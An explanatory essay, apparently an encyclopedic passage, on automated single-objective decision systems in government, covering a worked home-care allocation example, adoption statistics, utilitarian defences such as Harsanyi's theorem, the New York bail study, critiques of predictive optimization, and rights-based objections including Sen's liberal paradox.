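# Rights, pluralism and arbitrary treatment when automated systems govern by a single objective

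## What a single-objective system is and what it decides

Governments and firms use software to decide, or help decide, who gets medical care, a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a visit from an inspector. Some of this software is a *single-objective system*, which ranks every possible decision by one number, its *objective*, and picks the best. The objective may be a quantity to maximise, such as the total health gained by all patients, or one to minimise, such as cost or prediction error. To get one number for many people, the designers have to combine different people's gains and losses, which is called *aggregation*.

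Supporters see governing by a single objective as the way to do the most good with scarce means. Critics object that it overrides individual rights, imposes one ranking of values on people who disagree about values, and can treat a person arbitrarily. How far each claim holds depends a good deal on how the decision is made.

### From data to decision

An automated decision about a person usually takes four steps. When a US judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial, for example, the court's software starts with data such as the defendant's age and criminal record. It uses the data to calculate a score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss the court date or commit a new crime. It then uses thresholds to sort the scores into bands such as "low risk" and "high risk". Finally, the judge sees the band and chooses release, release under supervision, money bail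 or detention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) argues that developers mostly judge such tools by the accuracy of the score, although the tools exist to improve what happens to people afterwards.

The threshold is a separate choice. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool, estimates how likely patients are to have sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and alerts staff when the estimate is high enough. In an outside test that Liu and colleagues cite, it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. A hospital that lowered the threshold would catch more of the missed cases but send its nurses to more false alarms. Someone has to weigh nurses' time against patients' lives to set the threshold, and would still have to do so if the score were much better.

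Some agencies use an allocation rule instead of a threshold. A college might predict each applicant's grade average and admit the highest scorers until it has filled its places. Unlike under a threshold, each person's result then depends on everyone else's score as well as their own, so an applicant can lose a place because someone with a higher score applied.

The software does not always make the final decision, either. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. An *override* is an official's power to replace the system's result in an individual case.

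### Rules, trained models and allocators

Three quite different things go by the name of automated decision-making, and only one of them is a single-objective system in the full sense.

In the simplest case, officials write a rule and software applies it. For example, a statute sets out a formula for a benefit, and a program calculates each claimant's payment. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), quotes the Attorney-General's Department as saying that Australian federal agencies mostly rely on "relatively simple rules-based systems". The people who wrote the rule had one or more purposes, but the program does not compare possible decisions or maximise anything.

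Engineers train a model by taking records in which the answer is already known and adjusting the model until its predictions are as close to those answers as they can get. The objective is the measure of closeness. In the simplest version, fitting a straight line to data, engineers choose the line with the smallest sum of squared errors (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*). They train larger models on the same principle.

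An average can hide how errors are distributed among people. Suppose one model is wrong by 1 point about each of ten people, so its average squared error is 1.0. A second model is exactly right about nine of them and wrong by 3 points about the tenth, so its average squared error is 9 divided by 10, or 0.9. Training to minimise this average favours the second model, even though all of its error falls on one person.

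The known answers can be past human decisions that the model learns to copy, such as the grades teachers gave to essays, or outcomes that it learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan draw this distinction in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* In both cases the single objective governs the model's predictions, but it does not determine what the agency then does to people based on them.

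An allocator settles what happens to people by distributing a limited stock of something, such as hours, beds or inspections, to make a total as large as possible. Laufer and colleagues describe the three parts of such a problem. The decision variables are the quantities the agency can set, the objective is the figure to maximise, and the constraints limit which decisions the agency may consider. The method is older than machine learning. During the Second World War, mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union used an early form of it, linear programming, to plan activities ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

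A single agency may well use all three in sequence, with a written rule for who is eligible, a model to estimate how much each person would gain, and an allocator to share out the stock. This is one reason public debate tends to confuse them. Another is that the OAIC applies the term "automated decision making" to everything from simple calculators to machine learning. Barocas and colleagues note that ordinary software applying written rules produces problems that people commonly blame on machine learning, such as coding mistakes, a lack of discretion, and forms with no field for the relevant fact. Australia's Robodebt scheme, probably the best-known scandal involving automated decisions, relied on a formula for averaging incomes.

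The confusion can lead critics to mistake a benefits calculator's misapplication of a statute for evidence against maximising a total, and defenders to mistake a model's accuracy for a justification of how an agency uses its predictions.

### A worked example: 120 hours of home care

An agency has 120 hours of home care to give out each week among four people, and it can give no one more than 40. A model has estimated how much benefit each person gets from an hour. The agency wants the largest total benefit, so it looks for the hours that maximise

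1.0 × Ana's hours + 1.0 × Ben's hours + 0.9 × Cai's hours + 0.4 × Dee's hours.

Each person's gain per hour stays the same from the first hour to the last, so the solution is easy to find by hand. The agency gives the person with the highest gain per hour as many hours as the cap allows, moves on to the person with the next highest, and stops when the hours run out.

| | Benefit per hour | Hours that maximise the total | Best hours if Dee must get at least 20 |
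|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 40 | 40 |
| Cai | 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| Dee | 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total benefit** | | **116** | **106** |

Dee gets nothing. Suppose the law entitles anyone who cannot wash or eat unaided to 20 hours a week, and Dee qualifies. The complaint about rights is that the agency's sum leaves out this entitlement, so the result is the same whether or not Dee has it. A *right* is an individual's claim that officials may not override merely because others would gain more in total.

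The agency can respect the entitlement by adding a *constraint*, a condition that a decision must meet whatever the effect on the objective. If the constraint is "Dee gets at least 20 hours", the total falls least when those hours come from Cai, because he gains the least per hour of the other three recipients. He loses 20 hours worth 18 units, Dee gains 20 hours worth 8, and the total falls from 116 to 106. That 10-unit loss is sufficient reason to refuse Dee if the agency cares only about the total, but not if she has a right to the hours. Meeting the constraint still does harm, and in this case it falls on Cai alone, whose care drops by half.

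Rights are easy to confuse with constraints, but the budget of 120 hours and the cap of 40 are both constraints, and neither is anybody's right. Laufer and colleagues use the term "values-driven constraints" for conditions that designers add to secure an ethical minimum, as opposed to those that reflect limits on the agency's resources. It is disputed whether such a constraint, or a penalty subtracted from the total, captures all that a right involves.

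The second complaint concerns the figures in the first column, which depend on how somebody defined "benefit". Perhaps the agency counted hospital admissions avoided, and Dee scores 0.4 because her condition is permanent and seldom puts her in hospital. If it had counted relief from pain and distress, her figure might have been 1.1. With the other three figures unchanged, Dee, Ana and Ben would then get 40 hours each and Cai none, for a total benefit of 124. The totals of 124 and 116 measure different things, so the first is not an improvement on the second, and the agency cannot use arithmetic to decide which to care about. Writing down an objective, as Laufer and colleagues put it, "immediately invokes values judgements".

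An agency might try to include both goods in one score. Barocas and colleagues describe this approach in college admissions, where the usual method is to give each of several aims (academic promise, contribution to campus life, need) a weight and add them up. Setting the weights means judging how much each aim matters, and they think such composite scores seldom get a robust debate.

Two different ideas support this complaint. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values and no common scale that settles every conflict between them. If it is true, there may be no correct way to weigh pain against hospital admissions, so a pluralist doubts that the agency's scale can be right. *Reasonable disagreement* exists when people who reason well and in good faith continue to disagree about how to live. Someone who thinks a single correct scale exists can still accept that sensible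 people will never agree on what it is. They may therefore grant that the agency's scale could be right and still ask what entitles the agency to impose it.

For the third complaint, suppose the budget is cut to 60 hours. Ana and Ben tie at 1.0, so all the hours go to the two of them, and every division that respects the cap gives a total of 60. Ana could get 40 and Ben 20, or the reverse, or 30 each. The objective gives no reason to prefer any of these, including the equal split. The software has to choose one, and it may give Ana 40 simply because her record comes first in the file. Ben then gets half as much care as Ana for a reason unrelated to either of them. This is *arbitrary treatment* in the basic sense, a decision about a person that no relevant fact about that person explains. "Arbitrary" has other senses, which matter for deciding when such treatment is a wrong.

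Dee's complaint in the original case is different. She gets zero hours because of a fact about her, the 0.4 estimate, and she objects that this fact should not have been enough. But the two complaints can be hard to tell apart. With the full 120 hours available, Dee would get nothing at an estimate of 0.89, while at 0.91 she would get 40 hours and Cai would get nothing. If the model's estimates are uncertain by more than a few hundredths, as such estimates surely are, measurement noise may determine who gets full care and who gets none, even though a higher number can always be cited as the reason.

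### How widely governments use such systems

The main official counts cover artificial intelligence or automated decisions in general. They do not separate out single-objective systems, so they give only a rough upper limit.

The broadest survey is the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). It found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 member countries and in public services in 27, compared with 22 of 33 in the previous round. The answers describe 2023 and 2024, and Germany and the United States did not take part. The figures include many systems that make no decisions about people, such as an Icelandic chatbot that answers citizens' questions. They probably also leave out many simple calculators. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reproduces the formal definition of AI, which covers a system that "infers" how to produce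 its outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". A program that only applies a statutory formula arguably infers nothing.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses that US federal agencies reported for 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them, or 12.3%, as "high-impact", which means that the output serves as the principal basis for an outcome. That number depends on the definition. A year earlier, the test was whether a system would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and 32 uses that met the old test did not meet the new one, including tools that sort threats at FBI field offices.

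Many of the reported uses are also not yet in service. Where agencies gave the stage of development, Brookings found that nearly 60% were in pilot or earlier. Estimates of growth deserve little weight because they differ widely. Brookings puts the rise over 2024 at 69%, while the official figures in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) show a rise of 105%, based on a lower starting count and a different number of agencies.

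Australia counts automated decisions of every type, including calculators, and it is hard to learn which systems its agencies actually use. The OAIC found 64 statutes that authorise automated decisions, across 23 agencies. Four of the agencies disclosed in their mandatory public information that they used the power. The reviewers found outside evidence that two more did, and could not tell for the remaining 17. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's notice of *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*, the New South Wales Ombudsman listed 275 systems in use or planned in March 2024. Public registers would help, but only six of the 36 OECD countries keep an open one. The Dutch register holds over 1,300 algorithms and the British one holds 131 records, probably more because of differences in reporting than in use.

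Counts of systems also understate their reach, because one tool can affect many people. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk scores in pre-trial decisions. They give examples of private firms' systems but no totals. The lender Upstart predicts whether applicants can repay, and employers use the hiring platform Pymetrics to sort candidates.

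## The case for governing by one measurable goal

The home-care agency could have shared out its 120 hours without maximising anything, either by leaving each case to a caseworker's judgement or by following a statute that sorted people by age, income and household size. Supporters of a single objective usually argue for it by comparing it with these older methods. They think that both methods let some people's needs count for more than others' without good reason, and that officials who use them seldom learn whether their decisions worked.

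### Counting everyone equally

The moral argument comes from utilitarianism, the theory that an act or policy is right if it produces the greatest total benefit for the people it affects. Jeremy Bentham founded the tradition in the eighteenth century, and its Victorian defender John Stuart Mill credited him with the principle that each person counts for one and nobody for more. Equal benefits therefore matter equally, whoever receives them. If an hour of care does 1.0 units of good for Ana and 0.9 for Cai, an official who gives the hour to Cai values his benefit above Ana's and owes her an explanation. Utilitarians therefore see adding up benefits as a form of equal treatment, although it can leave people with very unequal shares.

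Few people would want to run their private lives by one measurable goal. The philosopher Robert Goodin agrees, but argues in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that the features that make utilitarianism unattractive in a friend are the ones we want in an official. It is impersonal, which is a fault in a parent, but public servants "must not play favorites". It is calculating, and we would rather our friends were kind without working out the effects, but an official who acts without thinking about consequences is irresponsible. It also has no place for ideals that demand sacrifice and benefit nobody. A private person may give up a great deal for such an ideal, but a government that forces the sacrifice on unwilling citizens wrongs them.

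Goodin also answers the worry that people want different things. He would have officials promote people's basic interests, the resources and capabilities that are useful to them whatever their ultimate aims. He thinks these interests are much the same across a society, so officials can find a common scale for them more easily than for pleasures or preferences.

The argument supports impartial officials more firmly than maximising ones, since a queue or a lottery is also impartial. Goodin is concerned with policies that affect many people at once, and according to the Independent Institute's review of the book, his point is that officials properly deal in aggregates and averages. The argument fits less well when a caseworker sets Dee's hours, because the caseworker can find out a good deal about Dee. Critics add that a sum leaves out the separateness of persons, because Ana's gain does not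 make up for Dee's loss.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Goodin assumes that benefits to different people can be added together, an assumption many mid-twentieth-century economists did not share. John Harsanyi recounted in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that followers of Vilfredo Pareto had discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable satisfactions, and that Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with whatever formula suited a person's ethical judgements. Harsanyi proved that a few modest-looking conditions rule out every formula except a weighted sum.

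The theorem concerns choices under risk, so the options include gambles such as a treatment with a 70% chance of success. In a common modern form, it has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Roughly, the person can rank all the options without going round in circles, tiny changes in probability do not reverse a firm preference, and mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions does not change their order. Such a person chooses as if maximising the average of a number, called *utility*, with each possible result weighted by its probability.
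2. The preferences that guide society's choices satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

The conclusion is that society must rank options by

weight 1 × Ana's utility + weight 2 × Ben's utility + … and so on for everyone,

with every weight above zero.

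Two coin tosses show why. The status quo counts as zero for Ana, for Ben and for society. An outcome has social value *a* if only Ana gains one unit of utility, *b* if only Ben does, and *c* if both do. The first toss decides whether Ana alone or Ben alone gains, and the second decides whether both gain or neither does. Ana and Ben each expect half a unit from either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by the third premise society is too. By the second premise, society values a toss at the average of its two results, which is (*a* + *b*)/2 for the first and *c*/2 for the second. These must be equal, so *c* = *a* + *b*. The value of helping both people is therefore the sum of the values of helping each alone, and society gives no extra weight to how the gains are spread. Changing the odds extends the reasoning to gains of other sizes.

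Someone who dislikes inequality may well prefer the second toss, in which neither person can end up ahead of the other. The economist Peter Diamond also objected that, under the premises, giving people a fair chance has no value. But an agency whose choices fit no weighted sum must give up either one of the expected-utility axioms or the link between its choices and what everyone prefers.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Ana's utility scale would describe her preferences just as well if all its numbers were doubled, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody finds a way to compare her units with Ben's. If the benefit figures in the home-care example were utilities, a planner could give Dee a weight of 3, raising her 0.4 to 1.2 and putting her first in line. Bentham's rule of counting everyone equally therefore needs a further premise. Amartya Sen questioned whether numbers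 that describe a person's choices between gambles measure how well off that person is. An agency that maximises hospital admissions avoided is not maximising utility in either sense, so it cannot appeal to Harsanyi unless admissions track what its clients prefer.

### Consistency between cases

Caseworkers and judges also weigh people's interests, but inconsistently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call unwanted variation in judgements of the same case "noise". The Next Big Idea Club's summary of their book, *Noise*, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.5 years.

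Underwriters at the same insurer can also set very different premiums for the same case. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) describes a 2015 study in which 48 underwriters at a large company set premiums from realistic case summaries, as they did in their jobs. Executives expected two competent underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the average premium, so if two premiums averaged $10,000, one underwriter might charge $7,250 and the other $12,750.

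*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes several causes of the variation. Some people are consistently harsher than their colleagues, some differ only on particular kinds of case, and a radiologist may read the same mammogram differently on two different days. A program with fixed weights does not vary in these ways. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) argues that public agencies using algorithms prevent unequal treatment to the extent that they remove noise, though he accepts that an algorithm can also perpetuate discrimination in its data.

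Consistency is worth having, but it does not guarantee accuracy. A program that underestimates Dee's need will do so at every review and for everyone like her, whereas one of several caseworkers might have noticed the mistake. Consistency also does not favour optimising in particular, because any fixed rule removes noise. Australia's Robodebt formula, for example, treated identical records identically. Supporters of a single objective therefore also need evidence that it leads to better decisions.

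### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence comes from New York City's courts between 2008 and 2013, before the state rewrote its bail law. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) chose to study bail because the law required judges to make a prediction and little else. In New York, judges had to predict only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released.

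Their 2017 working paper covers 758,027 defendants. The researchers trained a model on 443,751 of these cases, using each defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race, and tested it on 110,938 others. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court.

It is harder to show that a court would do better by following the model, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may also have jailed them for good reasons missing from the records, such as how they behaved at the hearing.

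Researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. The judge a defendant faced depended largely on who was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The additional defendants whom strict judges jailed therefore resembled people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes are known. These additional detainees came from across the range of predicted risk, whereas judges who ranked risk well would have drawn them from the top. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an additional 6.3%.

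The study's more famous figures come from a simulation that re-ranks all defendants, including those whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. A court that followed the model could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed 41.8% fewer people without increasing missed dates. It could also have reduced the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. These numbers are less secure than the comparison between judges because they depend on the assumption that jailed and released people with similar records are alike. However, the results were broadly similar even when the researchers assumed large hidden differences. A second dataset, of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, gave smaller reductions of 18.8% and 24.5%.

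In another test of noise, the team trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, in effect to imitate a typical judge. If judges departed from their usual pattern because they had noticed something important, this model should have done worse than they did. It did much better, which suggests that the departures were mostly error. Judges also seem to give too much weight to the current charge, a systematic mistake that *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, calls "Current Offense Bias".

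These results measure what a court could gain by following the model, but Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such tools only as aids. Officials may not follow the advice they get, as the caseworkers who ignored their employment tool showed. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 50%. Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame if someone they release commits a violent crime, and a lenient recommendation reduces the blame they would face. If so, the tool changed decisions without necessarily making the judges better informed.

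In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate the gains more broadly, using algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They divided each algorithm's value to the public by its net cost to the government. The ratio was infinite in all four areas, which means the algorithm would pay for itself. They conclude that governments should spend much more on developing and testing these tools, but not that governments should roll them out. The estimates predate the systems of 2025 and 2026.

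Even when better predictions improve welfare, the money may do more good if spent on more help. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) works out, for several statistical models, when better predictions improve welfare more than giving help to more people. In the home-care example, suppose that Dee would really gain 1.0 an hour and the estimate of 0.4 is an error. With a perfect model, the agency would move Cai's 40 hours to her and add 4 units to the total. If the agency kept the faulty model and bought 20 more hours, those hours would go to Dee, the only person still below the cap, and add 20 units. The better choice depends on what each would cost.

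### An objective that people can read

A judge who jails someone may not know how much the charge or the defendant's manner influenced the decision. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that human decision-making is itself a kind of algorithm, and may be more complex and more open to abuse than an automated one. Written rules are easier to read, but their purpose may be unclear. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which criticises predictive systems, relays Johnson and Zhang's account of how welfare rules are made. In that account, legislators start with a vague idea of who deserves help and pick categories that seem relevant. They rarely test the result, and a well-organised group such as veterans can get its own category added.

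When an agency has to write down its objective, outsiders can criticise it precisely. The firm Optum sold a tool, ImpactPro, that chose patients for a special care programme by predicting their healthcare costs. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost was a poor measure of need, partly because some groups have less access to care, so less is spent on them when they are equally ill. A separate proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by how long each patient would probably live after a transplant. Critics pointed out that patients whose kidneys failed young would be more likely to get one, which weakened the incentive to look after failing kidneys. This objection was one reason the proposal failed. Nobody could have raised either objection so precisely against a doctor's private judgement.

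This advantage depends on disclosure, which the Australian reviewers found patchy. Even when the objective is published, a defendant may know that a model minimises errors in predicting missed court dates and still not know why it gave him a high score.

### The reply from Wang and colleagues

*Against Predictive Optimization* is the most systematic reply to the practical side of this case. Wang and colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers bail tools but not benefits calculators. Developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and Wang and colleagues argue that tools that fail to deliver these benefits cannot legitimately decide about people. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 probable examples, and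 checked eight especially consequential ones for seven flaws.

The table sets an example of each flaw beside the New York bail model, which is among the best-tested systems of this kind.

| Flaw | Example in Wang and colleagues | The New York bail model |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student about to leave because of a move to another city gains little from help with coursework | Jail does prevent missed court dates, but the simulation offered only jail or release |
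| The measured target is not the real goal | Courts care about crime, but records show arrests, which also depend on policing | A minor problem, since New York law asked about missed court dates and courts record them |
| The training data do not match the cases in use | Some places that used one risk tool had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data | The researchers tested it on the city it came from, so it could fail elsewhere |
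| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, did no better than people with little or no legal expertise | About 44% of released defendants in the riskiest 1% came to court |
| Error rates differ between groups | If groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same for each cannot give them equal rates of false alarms | The racial gap in jailing could shrink, but the mathematical limit still applies |
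| People cannot contest the result | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Unknown, because a simulation has no appeals |
| People adapt to the measure | Defendants can give COMPAS's questionnaire the answers that lower their score | Little scope, since age, charge and record are hard to fake |

Wang and colleagues report at least some evidence of all seven flaws in each of their eight tools. In their 2023 draft, however, they rate the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, which they attribute largely to developers' secrecy. They also chose tools for their importance and reach. The results are therefore a fair warning about what agencies are likely to buy, but they cannot show that a careful agency could do no better. Wang and colleagues allow for this by proposing a presumption against such tools, which a developer can rebut by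 answering each objection.

The sharpest disagreement is over the first flaw. Kleinberg and co-authors had earlier compared some policy decisions to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, so a forecast is all you need. Bail looks similar because jail prevents defendants from fleeing, so the only unknown is who would flee if released. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem in which prediction alone identifies the best intervention. For example, a court could help defendants turn up, and ranking them by risk cannot show whether that would work better than jail. Both sides can be right. The bail study gives good evidence that judges rank defendants badly, but none that jailing the riskiest is the best response to missed court dates.

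Coglianese and Lai ask in each case whether people or machines would do the job better. That test is easy for a machine to pass in bail decisions, where judges released nearly half of the riskiest defendants and jailed safer ones. Wang and colleagues demand more than this when the state alone decides, the stakes are high and the decision imposes a burden, as with bail. Yet they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm, so they also compare a system with its alternatives.

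One alternative they suggest is a simpler formula that people can check. In the bail data, the complex model's gains over the judges were 25% larger than those from logistic regression, a standard method that gives each factor a fixed weight. A court could therefore have kept about four-fifths of the improvement with a formula whose weights a defence lawyer could read.

Most of the seven flaws concern systems built to predict accurately, and they are weaker objections to maximising benefit. The home-care agency estimates how much an hour of care would help each person, which is what it needs to know for the decision. But records of who fell ill are a poor guide to how much care would help. The agency would have to run trials or make careful comparisons among its own clients, perhaps for years. Wang and colleagues point out that predictive tools appeal to buyers largely because they promise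 to work without such studies.

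## The objection that rights limit what a total may buy

Suppose the home-care agency ran the trials that buyers of predictive tools hope to avoid, and its estimates of benefit were exactly right. It would then assign its 120 hours where they did the most good, and Dee would get none. Critics who appeal to rights think the agency might still wrong her.

### Separate lives

Someone who goes to the dentist accepts an hour of discomfort to avoid months of toothache, which makes sense because the same person gets both the discomfort and the relief. Utilitarians apply similar reasoning to a whole society, so that a loss to one person can be worth imposing if others gain more. The philosopher John Rawls objected to this step in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, utilitarianism.net).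 Dee goes without help to wash and eat, while Ana, Ben and Cai get the benefit. No single person receives the total of 116 units, so nobody can set Dee's loss against it.

Robert Nozick took the point further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that society consists only of individuals, each with one life, and is not itself a being that gives something up for its own later good. In his view, an official who sacrifices one person for the "social good" harms that person and helps some others, with no further benefit to society as a whole.

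Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, a Japanese article on Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism, argues that the objection is about justification, though it is easily taken as a complaint about unequal shares. On this reading, Rawls's complaint is that utilitarians picture people as containers into which an imaginary administrator pours satisfactions, whereas ordinary morality allows each person to demand reasons that make sense from their own point of view. The objection would then apply even if Dee's figure were 1.1 and she got 40 hours, since she would get them only because the sum happened to favour her.

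The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare denied that utilitarians ignore anyone's separateness. *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, quotes his argument. Concern for someone means seeking their good, so equal concern for everyone means giving their interests equal weight, as utilitarians do. Hare is right that the agency counted Dee equally. But the agency would do the same sum if all four sets of gains and losses fell within a single life, and Rawls argues that the difference between the two cases ought to matter.

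Prioritarianism, which would give Dee's benefits extra weight because she is badly off, may not help. Michael Otsuka argues in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012) that it fails to respect the distinction between persons in much the same ways as utilitarianism. A weighted sum still lets a large enough gain to some people outweigh a loss to someone else.

The objection faces a difficulty because Cai is a separate person too. If the agency guarantees Dee 20 hours, Cai loses 18 units and is not compensated. That people lead separate lives cannot settle who should bear a loss, so critics also need an account of what each person is entitled to. Rawls and Nozick gave very different accounts. Rawls allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, while Nozick thought the state should do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts.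 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Peter Singer took Nozick's book as evidence that Rawls's objection leads to an unacceptable conclusion (a *reductio*).

Singer's inference depends on taking the objection to its extreme. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can accept that the separateness of persons limits what a total can justify without accepting that one person's gain can never justify another's loss.

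### Constraints, goals and trumps

An agency might try to respect rights by counting every violation as a loss in its objective. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights" and objects to making rights part of the objective. In his example, a crime has enraged a mob, which is about to kill people and burn their homes. An official could prevent this by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If his goal is to minimise total rights violations, weighted by seriousness, he should do it, because one unjust punishment is less bad than many killings.

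Nozick instead treats rights as *side constraints*. The official may pursue his goal only through acts that do not themselves violate anyone's rights, so he may not punish the innocent man, even to prevent worse violations by the mob. Nozick traces the idea to Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. The principle forbids using someone this way even if doing so would reduce how often people are used.

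The rule that Dee must get at least 20 hours has the same form as a side constraint, but Nozick would not have accepted it. His constraints mainly prohibit aggression. He thought that one can fail to give people things they greatly need without violating their rights, and he put taxes on earnings from labour on a par with forced labour. His argument may therefore help a defendant whom a court jails for other people's safety, but it does not help Dee, who has to rely on a statute or on a theory such as Rawls's that includes claims to assistance.

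Nozick declined to say whether an official may break a constraint to avert a catastrophe. Ronald Dworkin gave a more flexible account in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he compared rights to trumps in a card game. A right overrides the ordinary argument that a policy would make people better off overall, but a sufficiently urgent goal may override the right. On this account, the agency cannot refuse Dee's 20 hours just to keep the total up, but it might be allowed to suspend them during an epidemic.

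Dworkin also argued that utilitarians need rights to keep their own promise of equality. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own life, from external preferences, which are about how others should live. Suppose a town council wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and most residents dislike a small religious group. If the council counts that dislike, the group may lose its meeting place. Its members' wishes then count for less in effect, even though the council gave every preference the same weight, and a right to worship protects them from this.

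### Sen's paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that external preferences cause trouble even for a standard much weaker than maximising a total. His theorem concerns any method that takes individuals' rankings of the options and produces a ranking for society. It has three conditions:

1. The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher. This is the *Pareto principle*, or unanimity.
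3. At least two people each have a small personal sphere. For each of them there is at least one pair of options on which that person's own preference settles how society ranks the pair.

Sen proved that no method can meet all three conditions without sometimes producing a circular ranking. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a pornographic book. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

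| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If only Lewd's reading is at issue, the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it. This is in Lewd's personal sphere and he prefers to read, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is likewise up to Prude, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by unanimity society must rank it higher. The result is a cycle:

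Prude reads it > Lewd reads it > nobody reads it > Prude reads it.

Whichever option society chooses, one of the three conditions ranks another above it.

The proof uses no sums or comparisons of how strongly people feel, so a planner cannot avoid its conclusion by measuring preferences better. It applies to Harsanyi's weighted sums because one of his premises includes unanimity. A planner who maximises such a sum will never choose "Lewd reads it", since "Prude reads it" scores higher for both men. Whatever the weights, the planner must either make Prude read a book he does not want to read or stop Lewd from reading one he does, so one of them loses control over his own reading.

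The paradox also arises for other ideas of liberty. Philip Pettit's republican account defines freedom roughly as not being under someone else's arbitrary power, and Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this kind of freedom conflicts with unanimity in much the same way. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still occur even if the theory allows people to understand the same events differently, a change that some had hoped would ease the problem.

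How far this matters for automated systems depends on what they count. If the home-care agency counts hospital admissions avoided, nobody's opinion of how Dee should live affects the total, so Sen's example does not apply. It is more likely to apply to a housing office that assigns flats to maximise tenants' reported satisfaction, because tenants may have strong feelings about their neighbours' religion or private lives.

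### Ways out of the paradox

Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham proposed a narrower liberalism, with no general presumption in favour of a person's free choice when it affects others' welfare. Since Prude minds what Lewd reads, Lewd's choice of reading would not be protected and the conflict would disappear. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, called this liberalism an "empty box". It protects people's freedom only when nobody objects, which is when they least need protection.

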